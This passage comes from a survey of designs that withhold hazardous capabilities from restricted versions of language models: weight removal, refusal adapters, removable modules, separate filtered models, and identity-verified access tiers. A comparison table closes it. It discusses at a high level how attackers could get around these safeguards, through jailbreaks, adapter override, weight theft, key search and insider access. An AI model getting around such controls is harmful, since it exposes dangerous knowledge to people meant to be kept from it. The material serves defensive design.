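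Developers would also like to do this with models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into parts added to a finished model and then cuts those parts out. The cut alone left between 30.5 and 36.6 points of biology knowledge on WMDP in the remaining weights, which a further cleanup step had to remove. Gradient masking by itself did very little, because it keeps new knowledge out of the original weights but does not remove what is already there. Starting during pretraining is therefore much safer, but it requires planning the versions before the model exists.

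### Adapters, modules and separate models

Some schemes with detachable parts leave the capability in the model. For each feature that a company wants to lock, *Locket* (2025) trains an adapter that makes the model refuse requests for it. The training includes attacks on the model's activations to make the refusals harder to bypass. The scheme suits a company that runs the model on its own server and sells features separately. Like other restricting adapters, though, it would not keep locked features from someone who stole the weights, because the skill stays in the backbone.

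*FlexOlmo* (2025) puts the knowledge itself in detachable modules. Different organisations can train these modules separately on their own data, and whoever runs the model can include or exclude each one. A version without a particular module lacks any knowledge that only that module learned. As with the hospital adapters in AdapterSwap, this works only if the shared part of the model has not learned the same things from other data.

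El Feghali and colleagues object that such designs force a developer to withhold part of an open model, and that modules are harder to distribute securely than keys because they are much bigger. Both are inconvenient, but withholding the weights is an advantage when the material is dangerous. An attacker can spend years searching a published Tiered Language Model for its key, whereas a module the developer never published isn't in the file at all.

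Fully separate models give the cleanest division, if the filter caught everything. The restricted model can run on different machines from the permissive one, so a routing mistake or a theft need not expose both. With removable modules, the company's server normally holds the core and all the modules. A thief who copied everything would have the full permissive version, and a server that attached the wrong module would give the permissive version to the wrong customer. Deleting the modules from a copy, such as an open release, protects that copy, but the company must still guard the full set it keeps.

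### Who should get the missing part

In each of these designs, someone must decide which users may have the sensitive material. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a model can't make this decision from the request alone. A question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus harder to stop. An attacker can lie about their background in the chat, but would find it harder to fake a biosafety certificate.

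He proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set a check for each one. Identity checks, which he prices at under $2 per user, would be enough for moderate risks, and the highest risks would require professional certification. The system would refuse sensitive requests by default and show the user which check would unlock the answer. These checks would also make it harder to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, because many of those questions would need approval too.

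Wybitul considers several ways to detect the category. Separate models are robust but impractical if a company needs dozens. Filters already work, though they may be less capable than the model they monitor. He prefers expert modules that switch on when a question requires their knowledge. The system can then check the user's permission, and an attacker who kept a module off to avoid the check would also lose the module's knowledge. In 2025 this was only an idea. Roland and colleagues have since shown that removable modules can hold such knowledge, but their system switches modules on according to the customer's permissions and does not detect when a question requires one.

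His case is strongest for requests that models already refuse. If a company requires verification only for those, no honest user is worse off and some are better off. He adds that this need not reduce safety, because the company can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, but that depends on how well the checks work. The people who reached Mythos Preview reportedly had help from someone at a contractor who already had some access, so stricter application forms would not have stopped them.

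Requiring verification for answers that are now freely available is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but the burden would fall almost entirely on biologists and biology students, some of whom would face it every day. He acknowledges that some knowledge may be essential to both harmless and harmful work, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could be shut out. Linking people's names to their questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Anthropic's business customers made a related complaint about data retention.

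Verification doesn't replace technical safeguards either. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyberdefenders better access to AI than attackers, notes that if filters separate the two groups, they still have to resist jailbreaks, and the company must reliably authenticate its users. Removing the capability from the restricted version eliminates the jailbreak problem, at least for attackers who can't retrain the model or supply the missing knowledge themselves. Every design in the table still requires reliable authentication.

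| Design | What the restricted version lacks | What an attacker must obtain | Training cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Models | The arrangement of the weights that uses the private material | Nearly all of the key | About 5% more pretraining computation, plus private fine-tuning | 650 million weights; 180 million for the attacks |
| Filtered pretraining | Knowledge found only in the removed documents | Specialist data for retraining, or documents to put in the prompt | Under 1% extra for the filter | 6.9 billion |
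| Selective gradient masking | Knowledge held in the deleted weights | The deleted weights, data for retraining, or documents | 5–6% more computation for the same general quality | 254 million |
| Removable modules | Knowledge held in the missing modules | The modules, data for retraining, or documents | About the same as one ordinary run | 5 billion |
| *Locket* | Nothing, since the model only refuses | A way to remove or override the adapter | One adapter per locked feature | – |
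| *FlexOlmo* | Knowledge held only in the excluded modules | The modules, or similar data | One separately trained module per dataset | – |
| Separate filtered models | Knowledge found only in the removed documents | The other model, data for retraining, or documents | One full run per version | 800 million for a set of five |
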